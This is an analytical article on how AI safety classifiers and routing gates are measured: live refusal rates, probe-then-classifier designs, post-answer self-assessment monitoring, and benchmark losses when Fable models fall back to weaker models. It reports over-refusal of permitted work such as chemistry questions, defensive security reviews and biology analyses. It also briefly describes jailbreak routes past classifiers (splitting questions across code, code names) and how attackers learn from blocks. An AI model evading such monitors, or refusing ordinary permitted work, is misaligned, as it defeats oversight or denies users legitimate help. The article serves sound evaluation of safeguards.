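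Once a test is public, developers can train on it. Liu found 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark of injection attacks, in PIGuard's training data. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in a BIPIA test but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. These figures concern missed attacks, but training on a set of harmless prompts could similarly make a guard's false positive rate look better. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a 4.8% false positive rate on XSTest for a guard named Arbiter. XSTest has been public since 2023, so this low rate is weaker evidence than it would be on new prompts.

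Most of these tests send one short prompt in a new conversation. They don't cover long sessions in which earlier text can trigger a gate again, or check whether a user could rephrase the request or a fallback model could do the work. Liu's test is closer to real use because it groups tool outputs by task. But it replays a fixed list of tool calls, so it can't show whether an agent could find another route after a flag.

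A block rate on borderline prompts is also a poor guide to ordinary use unless the tester knows how often users send such prompts, which only counts from live traffic can show. Suppose a gate blocks 20% of borderline harmless requests and 0.1% of all other harmless requests. If one harmless request in a thousand is borderline, the gate blocks 0.12% of harmless requests overall, but if half of them are, it blocks about 10%.

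## Counts from live traffic

Only a developer can count how often a gate acts on real user requests. Anthropic has published such counts for two generations of a weapons classifier and for the gates on Fable 5. These counts range from 1 query in 2,000 to almost 1 session in 20, and much of that spread comes from what Anthropic chose to count.

### From written rules to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first generation in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They started from a constitution, a written list of what a classifier should block and what it should let through. For chemical weapons, the harmful side of the list included buying restricted chemicals and scaling up production. The harmless side included common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry. It also included crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier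 covered only chemical weapons and the main model's training had to deal with the rest.

A language model without safety training then wrote requests for the items on both sides, along with harmful and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues translated and paraphrased these examples, wrapped some in known jailbreaks, added ordinary harmless text from contractors, and trained two classifiers on the mixture. One classifier reads the request, and the other reads the answer as it appears. The second classifier updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

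Adding examples generated from the harmless half of the list improved robustness to attacks by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognizes harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without blocking more of it. If the classifier keeps blocking a harmless subject, the developer can add it to the list, generate new examples and retrain.

An early prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. An improved version covering the same weapons refused about 1.74%. The paper's headline figure, a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, comes from a third version that covered only chemical weapons.

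Sharma and colleagues measured that rise on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. With so few, the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.59 points. The size of the rise was also partly a design decision. They had picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks while adding no more than 0.5 points of false positives on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

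The classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. They added 23.7% to computing costs, mainly because the input classifier has to process everything the main model processes. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600.

The same chemical-weapons classifiers blocked far more when the subject was chemistry.

| Test material | Blocked by the classifiers |
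|---|---|
| random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam | 1.5% |
| users' chemistry questions from WildChat | 3.4% |
| chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science exam | 26% |

The WildChat figure is in addition to the 3.6% that the main model refused by itself. Graduate-level chemistry questions would have triggered the classifier nearly 70 times as often as the average conversation did. Larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on the two exams at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem was that small classifiers lacked the capacity to tell difficult chemistry from weapons work.

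### A cheap probe and a second look

Attackers found two ways around the first generation. They could scatter a harmful question across a piece of computer code and have the model reassemble it, or have the model use code names. An output classifier that checks only the answer is unlikely to stop a text about "food flavorings," even if the request made clear that the flavorings were chemical reagents.

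*Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Running it on all traffic cost 50% more than the first generation, so the final system uses it sparingly:

1. While the main model writes, a linear probe takes a weighted sum of the model's activations at each token. The sum is a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful.
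2. If the score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which reads both sides of the conversation.
3. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's score.
4. If the total is too high, the system refuses.

For both scores, zero means even odds of harm. Suppose the probe scores a suspicious-looking chemistry answer at +2, and the classifier, whose input includes the student's original question, scores it at −3. The weighted total is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so with a threshold of zero the answer goes through. If the classifier's score had been −2, the total would have been +0.2 and the student would have received a refusal.

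The probe needs almost no extra computation because it reuses the main model's activations. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations. But a single flag ends the answer, so one odd word could cut off a harmless reply. Averaging the score over neighboring tokens reduced this risk. The probe still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is a good reason not to refuse a request based on the probe alone.

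Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a new system normally scores real requests without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated.

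The paper compares four systems. A serious jailbreak here is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Live queries refused | Serious jailbreaks per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| first generation, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
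| probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone and one-eighth as much as the two-classifier version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added compute at about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The first is a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals across 5,000 conversations, for a classifier that covered only chemical weapons, while the second is a share of all queries, for a system that also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the researchers rebuilt the first-generation system and tested it on live queries, it refused 0.073%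 of them, so the drop from there was about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. These four rates aren't a controlled comparison either, because the systems guarded different Claude models or were measured in different periods.

Nor does the paper support the word "harmless." It counts every refused query, and it reports no review of which refusals were mistakes.

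The fall in jailbreaks is based on very few events, 13 for the first generation and one for the final system. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the first, 198,000 attempts would still have produced at most one serious jailbreak about 12% of the time.

*AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* notes that Google DeepMind independently published a similar two-stage design for Gemini in the same month, so the basic design does not depend on one company's traffic.

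### Under 5% of sessions

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the new classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure and the 0.05% figure could describe the same gate, despite the apparent hundredfold difference. A gate that flags 0.05% of calls at random will interrupt 4.9% of sessions that are 100 calls long. If every session were a single call, a 5% session rate would mean that 5% of calls were flagged. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how long sessions are and how flags cluster within them.

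The share of sessions flagged can also understate how much work the gate affects, because long sessions have more chances to trigger a flag. Suppose 95 sessions of ten calls each pass without a flag, and five sessions of 200 calls each trigger one. The gate affects only 5% of the sessions, but those sessions contain 1,000 of the 1,950 calls, or 51%. In the apps, where a conversation stays on the weaker model after a switch, a flag near the start of a long session could lower the quality of nearly all the work in it. Anthropic wrote that Fable performs effectively the same as Mythos in sessions with no fallback, but those sessions may make up 95% of the total while containing a much smaller share of the work.

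The gates also covered different topics. The gate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* screens for help with a few kinds of weapons. Fable's gates covered offensive cybersecurity, broadly defined, and attempts to copy the model, and at launch they sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. A gate that covers more topics will flag more traffic even if it applies its rules perfectly, so the higher figure is not evidence that the classifier is less accurate.

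As in the theory section's example, an accurate overall average can be useless to a biologist. If 3% of sessions involve biology or chemistry, the gates could interrupt 90% of those sessions while the average across all sessions is still only 5%.

Finally, the 5% includes both correct and mistaken triggers. Isolating the mistaken ones would require knowing how many sessions were harmful and deciding whether to count the harmless biology requests that Anthropic diverted on purpose as false positives. Anthropic's later definition of a false positive excludes them.

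Anthropic published the figure on launch day and called it early data, so it probably describes testers and early customers better than the general public. Anthropic has since narrowed the gates, so the figure is not a reliable guide to Fable as people use it now.

### Checking after the answer

A classifier can also monitor traffic without blocking it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, the system adds a short hidden instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with a one-sentence explanation.

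Self-assessment takes little extra computing because Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. A separate classifier would have to read it all again. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computing needed to run the model. The user never sees the hidden exchange, and it does not enter the rest of the conversation.

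At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier is a language model working from written instructions, so these figures measure agreement between two automated systems. A harmful conversation that both miss doesn't count against self-assessment, and one that only self-assessment catches counts as a false positive.

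A 1% false-positive rate would be very high for a gate. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 out of a million conversations. Self-assessment would flag 780 of those and about 9,990 others, so the stronger classifier would reject 93% of its flags. A gate that acted on them would interrupt nearly 10,000 other conversations to stop those 780. In monitoring, the same flags only create a list for review, and staff can use the priority scores to decide where to start. The user already has the answer by then, so the review doesn't interrupt their work.

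凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's system groups flags by organization every night and passes accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team. Requiring several flags removes most random errors. If 1% of harmless conversations are flagged, a user who has 20 of them a day has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, but only a 0.1% chance of three or more if the errors are independent. The requirement helps much less when the subject matter causes the errors. If a toxicologist also has 20 conversations a day and the work triggers a flag in 20% of them, the chance of three or more flags is 79%. At the 1% rate, a company that sends 100,000 harmless conversations a day would collect about 1,000 false flags, so a raw count would be a poor way to compare large and small customers.

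Monitoring of this kind works best against misuse that takes many conversations. Zhang and colleagues write that it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. 凤凰网 describes one case in which Anthropic found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US. In September 2026, Anthropic traced a group using Claude to automate investment scams.

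But a check that runs after the answer can't retract it, so a developer needs an earlier check if a single reply could do serious damage. Self-assessment seems poorly suited to that role. When Anthropic tested it as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because a block, unlike a silent flag, immediately shows attackers which wording to change.

A mistaken flag may still lead an employee to read a harmless user's conversation, and a reviewer who misjudges it could restrict the account. For Fable, Mythos and later models of similar ability, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, and logs every time a person looks at it. A count of interrupted requests doesn't include these mistaken reviews and restrictions, though they are probably much rarer than interruptions would be if the same flags triggered refusals.

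### What live counts leave out

A log records the gate's decisions but not whether they were right. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a million queries produce 500 flags, few enough for a small group of specialists to read and label them all, though they would still struggle with dual-use requests.

Finding the harmful requests that got through is much harder. If 1 in 10,000 unflagged requests is harmful, a reviewer has to read about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding one. A second classifier can narrow the search. Self-assessment can be used this way, and Zhang and colleagues say it has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers. The search would still not find harmful requests that both systems miss.

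Logs of flags also show little about whether users finished their work. Suppose a gate flags 1,000 harmless users once each. The count is 1,000 whether 900 of them find another wording and finish or 900 of them give up. A user who tries five wordings before one gets through adds five flags, while a user who abandons the project after the first refusal adds one. So if two gates have the same rules, the one whose users give up sooner will have the lower flag rate.

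Counts from live traffic omit the requests that people have stopped making. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day, of which 2,000 are about biology. The gate flags half of the biology requests and 0.1% of the others, for an overall rate of 1.1%. If frustrated biologists take three-quarters of their requests elsewhere, the rate falls to 0.35%. The developer could then report that flags had fallen by two-thirds without having changed the gate.

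A shadow deployment avoids part of this problem, because a gate that doesn't act can't drive anyone away while Anthropic is measuring it. But the counts still leave out users who left because of an earlier gate, and they don't show how people will respond once the new gate starts refusing them.

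## The same model with and without its classifiers

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, so running the same tasks on both shows how much less work gets finished because of the gates. On harmless tasks, Mythos's score is roughly what Fable would score if its gates made no mistakes.

The tester has to run the model the same way with and without its classifiers, because small differences in setup can change the score. Harbor, which maintains the leaderboard for the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, measured OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81%. Anthropic tested the same model with the same agent software and reasoning setting on its own computers and got 83%. A two-point gap between scores from different testers may therefore have nothing to do with gates.

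### The gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Anthropic ran each task five times, for 445 trials per model, with the same software and reasoning setting. If a gate flagged a Fable trial, Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of it. This happened in 20.9% of the trials, or about 93.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
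| Fable 5 | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

Fable lost 3.7 points to its gates, which is 70% of Mythos's lead over Opus, although Opus took over in only a fifth of the trials. Suppose the diverted trials were typical, and Opus did as well on them as it does on average. Fable's score would then have been

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%

The expected loss is 1.1 points, or about five trials. The actual loss was more than three times as large, or about 16 trials, which leaves 2.6 points to explain.

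If the gates made no difference to the other trials, the whole loss of 3.7 points came from the 20.9% that were diverted. In that case, a diverted trial was about 18 percentage points less likely to succeed than it would have been with Mythos (3.7 / 0.209 = 17.7). On the benchmark as a whole, Opus was only 5.3 points behind Mythos.

### Possible reasons for the extra loss

The gates may have flagged the tasks where Mythos had its biggest advantage over Opus, just as the gate in the theory section flags only hard requests. If Mythos led Opus by 18 points on the flagged tasks and by only 2 points on the others, its overall lead would still be 5.3 points, and the fallbacks would account for the full loss.

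Switching models mid-task may also hurt performance. Opus has to continue a plan it did not make, possibly without the reasoning behind it. Anthropic has described earlier versions of Terminal-Bench as very sensitive to time limits, so time spent working out what has already been done could turn a success into a failure. In a test of writing exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the gates flagged Fable only after an average of 27 turns (steps of the agent's work). A late switch can also help if the stronger model has already solved the hardest part.

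The table shows three ways to arrive at the published scores, assuming Mythos would have succeeded on 88% of the diverted trials and 88% of the others. The figures for Opus are hypothetical.

| Explanation | Opus taking over midway | Opus starting the same tasks itself | Opus on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gates flag tasks that favor Mythos | 70% | 70% | 86% |
| Taking over midway is costly | 70% | 83% | 83% |
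| Some of each | 70% | 77% | 84% |

Chance could also explain some of the extra loss. If all the trials were independent, a score at least 2.6 points from the expected 86.9% would occur by chance about 23% of the time. If the gates had no effect, a gap as large as the 3.7 points between Fable and Mythos would occur about 11% of the time. These calculations somewhat overstate the role of chance, because both models did the same 89 tasks, so neither could have had an easier set. Still, this test alone is only moderate evidence that the gates lowered the score at all.

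These explanations would be much easier to separate with a record of each trial's task, whether and when a gate flagged it, and whether the trial succeeded. Anthropic could then compare Mythos and Opus on the flagged tasks to see how much of the loss comes from the choice of tasks. Comparing trials that Opus took over with trials that it started would give a rough estimate of how much switching lowers the success rate.

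That estimate would be rough because a flagged attempt may already have been unusual. For example, the agent might have tried something risky-looking because its first approach had failed. A cleaner experiment would switch to Opus at random points in trials that no gate had flagged. More attempts at each task would reduce the effect of chance.

The answer affects what Anthropic should fix. If the gates flag the tasks that most need the stronger model, Anthropic could make the gates more precise or choose a better fallback model. If switching models is itself the problem, it could pass on more of the first model's work or let the fallback model start again with a fresh time limit.

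Some of the flags may have been correct under Anthropic's rules, which deliberately cover dual-use work, so the 20.9% fallback rate can't be read as a false positive rate.

### Coding tests with almost no loss

On other tests, Fable and Mythos scored nearly the same. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems in software projects, and its Pro version requires larger changes, often across several files. OSWorld-Verified tests whether a model can operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard, and Toolathlon tests whether it can use office, shopping and data-analysis software. The last column shows how much lower Fable's score would have been if Opus had done every task from the start.

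| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Loss | Loss if Opus did everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% | 0.3 | 11.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 0 | 1.6 |
| Toolathlon | 61.7% | 61.7% | 59.9% | 0 | 1.8 |

SWE-bench Pro is the best evidence that the gates can let ordinary programming through, because Opus is so much weaker on it. If the gates had diverted a fifth of the trials, and those trials were typical, Fable would have lost 2.3 points. The observed loss of 0.3 points corresponds to diverting fewer than 3% of them. Anthropic gave Fable's score as a whole number, so the true gap could be as large as 0.8 points, which would still correspond to less than 8%.

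The equal scores on OSWorld-Verified and Toolathlon are much weaker evidence. Opus scores almost as well as Mythos on both, so the gates could have diverted many trials without visibly changing the average.

Toolathlon also measures consistency by giving each model three attempts at each of 108 tasks. Mythos solved 63 tasks on all three attempts and Fable solved 60, but Fable solved 74 at least once and Mythos solved 72. A gate that occasionally makes an attempt fail would make a model less consistent in this way, though differences of two or three tasks could easily be luck.

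Anthropic has not explained why Terminal-Bench triggered the gates so much more than SWE-bench seems to have. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents when it trained the cybersecurity classifier, because those tasks make widespread abuse possible, and this may be part of the reason. A harmless terminal session may also resemble an intrusion more closely than an ordinary bug fix does.

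### Work that the gates block as a category

Anthropic published no score for Fable on some kinds of tasks because its classifiers block nearly all of them. One example is ProgramBench, which gives an agent a compiled program and its documentation. The agent must write new source code that behaves the same way. People do this for legitimate reasons, but attackers also study compiled programs when they don't have the source code. In June, Anthropic wrote that its cybersecurity classifiers block this category of task.

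Mythos 5 passed 84% to 93% of the hidden ProgramBench tests, depending on how many working sessions it had, and Opus 4.8 passed 79% to 88%. If Opus did all the work, a Fable user's pass rate would drop by about five percentage points, and Anthropic's false positive rate would not include any of that loss.

The loss is far greater on the exploit-writing test, where Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 of 16 milestones and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. Fable's gates flagged 407 of its 410 attempts. The gates are meant to catch exploit writing, so this loss of performance is intended.

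Biology has a less clear-cut example. LAB-Bench FigQA asks questions about figures from biology papers, and Mythos 5 answered 88.9% of them correctly without tools. Anthropic reported that Fable scored lower because the biology classifiers flagged the images, but did not say by how much. Reading a published figure is ordinary scientific work, so the size of the drop would be more useful than many of the scores Anthropic did publish.

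By September, Anthropic was reporting ProgramBench scores of 86.3% for Fable 5 and 87.6% for Fable 5.1. In a related test with the gates on, several copies of Fable 5.1 worked together on each program. Anthropic reported that the fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of the sessions but that it completed fewer than 1% of all turns.

Both figures can be true because the sessions were long. If 72% of sessions had at least one fallback turn, and fewer than 1% of all turns went to the fallback, sessions must have averaged more than 72 turns. The gates seem to have disrupted most of the work when counted by session, but seem almost irrelevant when counted by turn. Neither figure measures how much the finished programs suffered, since a single turn could be trivial or could settle the design of the whole program. The test also used Opus 5 for every fallback, whereas the Claude apps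 send flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8.

### A larger gap in September

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, again with identical weights. It tested them on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a new set of 66 tasks emphasizing science and advanced engineering, including physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and computational biology. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The 5.1-point difference is equivalent to losing between three and four tasks completely.

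paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post on the launch, reported that a footnote from Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had no cybersecurity in them. If so, most of the flags behind it were probably mistakes or part of the safety margin. The biology gate could also have reacted to the computational biology tasks.

This gap is harder to attribute to chance than the one in June. Mythos attempted each task ten times and Fable 15 times, and Anthropic gives each score a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is therefore about 0.3 to 9.9 points. If gates had no effect, a gap this large would occur about 4% of the time, and gaps as large as those in June and September together would occur about 1% of the time.

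Anthropic also ran the older pair on the new test. Mythos 5 scored 45% and Fable 5 scored 42%, a gap of 3 points for the June models, compared with 5.1 points for the September ones. The increase is small enough to be chance, but it is surprising because Anthropic had made the cybersecurity gate more precise in the meantime. Anthropic tested the gate on real traffic that a language model had judged purely defensive, such as writing secure code and responding to break-ins. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of it than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5.

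Anthropic had also kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but its classifiers still block it from looking for them in compiled programs.

A more precise classifier can still lower the overall score by more than a less precise one did if the main model has improved and the fallback model has not. Mythos improved by 16 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 between June and September, while flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. Suppose Opus 4.8 would score 35% on this test, which is 10 points below the June model, Mythos 5, and 26 points below the September model. Diverting 30% of the trials to Opus would then lower the June score by 3 points, while diverting only 20% would lower the September score by 5.2 points. These diversion rates are invented, because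 Anthropic did not publish the real ones alongside the scores.

Opus 5, the fallback for biology, scored 52.3%. If it had taken over every diverted trial, and those trials were typical, the gates would have had to divert 59% of all trials to cause a loss of 5.1 points. The real rate was probably lower, and much of the loss probably came from the weaker fallback model or from tasks on which Mythos was especially strong.

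### When an interrupted task scores zero

Scores also depend on what the tester does after a gate intervenes. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, another model finished the task. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long computer tasks, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 received zero for any task in which the safeguards intervened. Fable 5 also received zero for such tasks on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows.

This rule can make a large difference. Suppose a model would average 80% on OSWorld 2.0 without gates, and the gates intervene in 5% of tasks, which are of typical difficulty. Scoring those tasks as zero lowers the average by 4 points. Letting Opus 5 do them instead, at its average of 75.4%, lowers it by about 0.2 points.

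The rule may also have affected the models' ranking. Fable 5 scored 72.9% on OSWorld 2.0, 2.5 points below Opus 5. If the safeguards intervened in about four of the 108 tasks, the zeros alone could explain that difference. Anthropic acknowledged that the rule probably lowered Fable's scores, but we can't tell from the two totals whether Fable 5 is worse at using a computer or was interrupted more often.

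Each scoring method matches some real users. A zero is realistic for an agent that uses the API without a fallback, but it would exaggerate the loss in the Claude apps.

When a developer publishes the number of interruptions, readers can set an upper limit on how much the gates lowered the score, even without a score for Mythos. On a corrected version of Toolathlon, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 77.8% of 324 trials. Opus 4.8 partly or fully completed 11 of the trials after a refusal, and the classifiers ended another four, which counted as failures. If all 15 trials failed because of the gates, and Fable would otherwise have succeeded in all of them, its score without gates would have been 82.4%. The gates therefore lowered its score by at most 4.6 points.

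The actual loss was probably closer to one point. Opus 4.8 scored 79.9% on this test by itself, so the 11 trials it took over probably turned out about as well as they would have otherwise. The four trials that the classifiers ended account for at most 1.2 points. Opus 5 scored 80.6% with its classifiers off, which is inside the range of 77.8% to 82.4%, so we can't tell from this test whether it or Fable 5.1 is better at these tasks.

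### The November models

Anthropic released a third pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. The benchmark table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives scores for both on only one test, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. The test has 70 tasks taken from scientific research, including the life sciences. Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

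A loss of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance, but the result is still informative because the fallback models score much lower. Opus 5, which receives flagged biology requests, scored 29.0% on this test in September. If the trials diverted to it were typical, each would be 46 points less likely to succeed, so a loss of 0.7 points corresponds to diverting about 1.5% of trials. Even a true loss of 5 points would correspond to diverting only about 11% of them.

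The gates may have improved since September, or these tasks may be less likely to trigger them. The table has no Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for the new pair, and Anthropic's September results have no score for Mythos 5.1 on the science test, so the two pairs can't be compared on the same test.

The same table gives no scores for Fable on the tests where the classifiers probably lower its performance the most. It lists only Mythos 5.2 on two cybersecurity tests (76.3% and 89.6%) and one test of designing proteins that bind to a target (85.1%). A biologist deciding whether to apply for access to Mythos can't learn from the table how much worse Fable would do at protein design.

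### From benchmark scores to users' work

Anthropic ran most of these tests itself and decided which pairs of scores to publish. It published some unflattering gaps, including the 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. But most rows in its September summary list a single score under both Fable and Mythos, which hides any difference between them, and few outsiders can run Mythos to fill in the missing scores.

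Reports can also be unclear about whether the classifiers were on. Anthropic's June system card gives Mythos 5 scores of 79% and 67.1% on two versions of OfficeQA, a test on old US Treasury documents, and describes the safeguard classifiers as on. The September card repeats both scores but describes the production safeguards as off. Treasury documents should rarely trigger the classifiers, so the setting probably made little difference to these scores, but it could greatly change the result of a cybersecurity or biology test.

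Benchmark tasks also differ from what people ask for. The gates diverted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but Anthropic reported at launch that the gates triggered in under 5% of users' sessions. If each affected session lost 18 points, as the diverted trials did, the average loss across all sessions would be less than one point. That average could be several points for a systems administrator whose work resembles Terminal-Bench and zero for a novelist.

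Users can also respond to a gate in ways that a benchmark agent usually can't. They may notice the change of model, reword the request and start again, so some tasks that would fail in a benchmark eventually succeed. Retrying still takes users extra time, which a score that counts only successes doesn't measure.

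## Outside benchmarks and repeat tests

Outside testers can't run Mythos, so they measure Fable with its gates on and must decide how to score any task that a gate interrupts. Some count the fallback model's answer as Fable's own, which gives a composite score. Others count the task as a failure, and a few leave it out of the results. On one science test, Fable 5 ranked second when the fallback model's answers counted and 94th when interrupted tasks counted as failures.

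### Three scores from the same answers

That test was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the API refused so many requests about biology and cybersecurity that the company used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Fable scored 93.18% with the fallback answers counted. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that it scored 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. Its score on the overall Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. GPQA must have little or no weight in that index, because even a weight of one-twentieth would have lowered the score by 1.9 points.

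The 37.6 points between the two GPQA scores are the questions that Opus answered correctly after Fable's gates stopped them. The gates must therefore have stopped at least 37.6% of the questions, and at most 44.4%, because Fable itself answered 55.6% correctly. Opus must then have answered at least about 85% of the stopped questions correctly. Neither score directly shows how much the gates lowered accuracy.

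Since no score can exceed 100%, users with a fallback model lost at most 6.8 points to the gates. Users without one lost at least 37.6 points, assuming Fable would have done at least as well as Opus on the flagged questions. A better fallback model would reduce the loss for users who have one, but it would also widen the gap between the two published scores.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate all three scores for the September model, which ran with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. The last column below comes from the published counts.

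| Test | Tasks with a fallback | Fallback answers counted | Counted as failures | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

The same SRE Bench runs yield a score of 42%, 23% or 11%, depending on how the tasks involving a fallback model are counted. Fable solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, which is 42%. The system solved 32 of the other 195, in which a fallback model took part, bringing the overall score to 23%. Counting all 195 as failures lowers it to 11%. If Fable would also have solved 42% of those 195 tasks on its own, the gates nearly halved its score. If the gates mostly flagged the hardest tasks, the loss was smaller. The 11% score is also a harsh measure of the system, since Fable may have done most of the work on some of the 195 tasks before the switch.

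On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the system solved 16 of the 23 tasks that involved a fallback (70%), compared with 86.5% of the others. With only 23 such tasks, the true success rate for tasks with a fallback could be anywhere from about 49% to 84%. Anthropic's June test also suggested that diverted trials succeed less often.

A composite score can consist entirely of another model's work. BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that Fable 5 ranked first on ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding compiled programs, although its gates had sent every task to the fallback model, Opus 4.8.

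Leaving out refused tasks can also change which model scores higher. *Claude Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8* (Fortuin and Fernandez, 2026) compared the two models for Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents. On the 917 tasks that both models completed, Fable averaged 92.9 out of 100 and Opus 92.0. Opus also completed 26 tasks that Fable refused. Four of these were defensive security reviews, including a request to check a web application for vulnerabilities before its release, and five were routine analyses of biological data.

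Counting those 26 refusals as zeros would lower Fable's average to 90.3. Opus would then lead by more than a point, provided it did about as well on those tasks as on the rest. With a fallback, Fable would have kept nearly all of its 92.9. A refusal rate under 3% would reverse the ranking because the models' scores were so close.

### How the choice of tasks changes the refusal rate

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before its launch and included fallback answers in the score. Fable came first on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, with a score of 64.9. It fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks, above the upper limit of 5% of sessions that Anthropic had given for ordinary use. Most of the fallbacks happened on science questions, which make up a larger part of these tests than of most people's work.

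The scoring rule matters less on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test covering many academic subjects, than on GPQA. Fable scored 53%, with a fallback on 9% of the questions. Opus, the fallback model, scores just under 46% on the whole exam. If it did equally well on the diverted questions, counting them as failures would lower Fable's score to about 49%, still ahead of Opus. The effect is smaller than on GPQA because the gates diverted far fewer questions and Opus probably got fewer than half of them right.

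A test's subject poorly predicts how often the gates will interrupt it. In June, Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all cybersecurity questions. In the same week, Compagna's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported no refusals when the model attempted 200 tasks that involved fixing vulnerabilities in real software, so the true rate for tasks of that kind is probably below 1.5%. Fixing a vulnerability may resemble ordinary programming more than looking for one does.

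Compagna's result also shows why testers should check the logs before blaming the gates. No gate was triggered, but only 19.0% of Fable's solutions passed the security tests, a middling result that readers might easily have attributed to its safeguards. Part of the explanation was that Fable exceeded the 40-minute limit on 15 tasks, more than any other combination of model and agent software that Compagna's group had tested.

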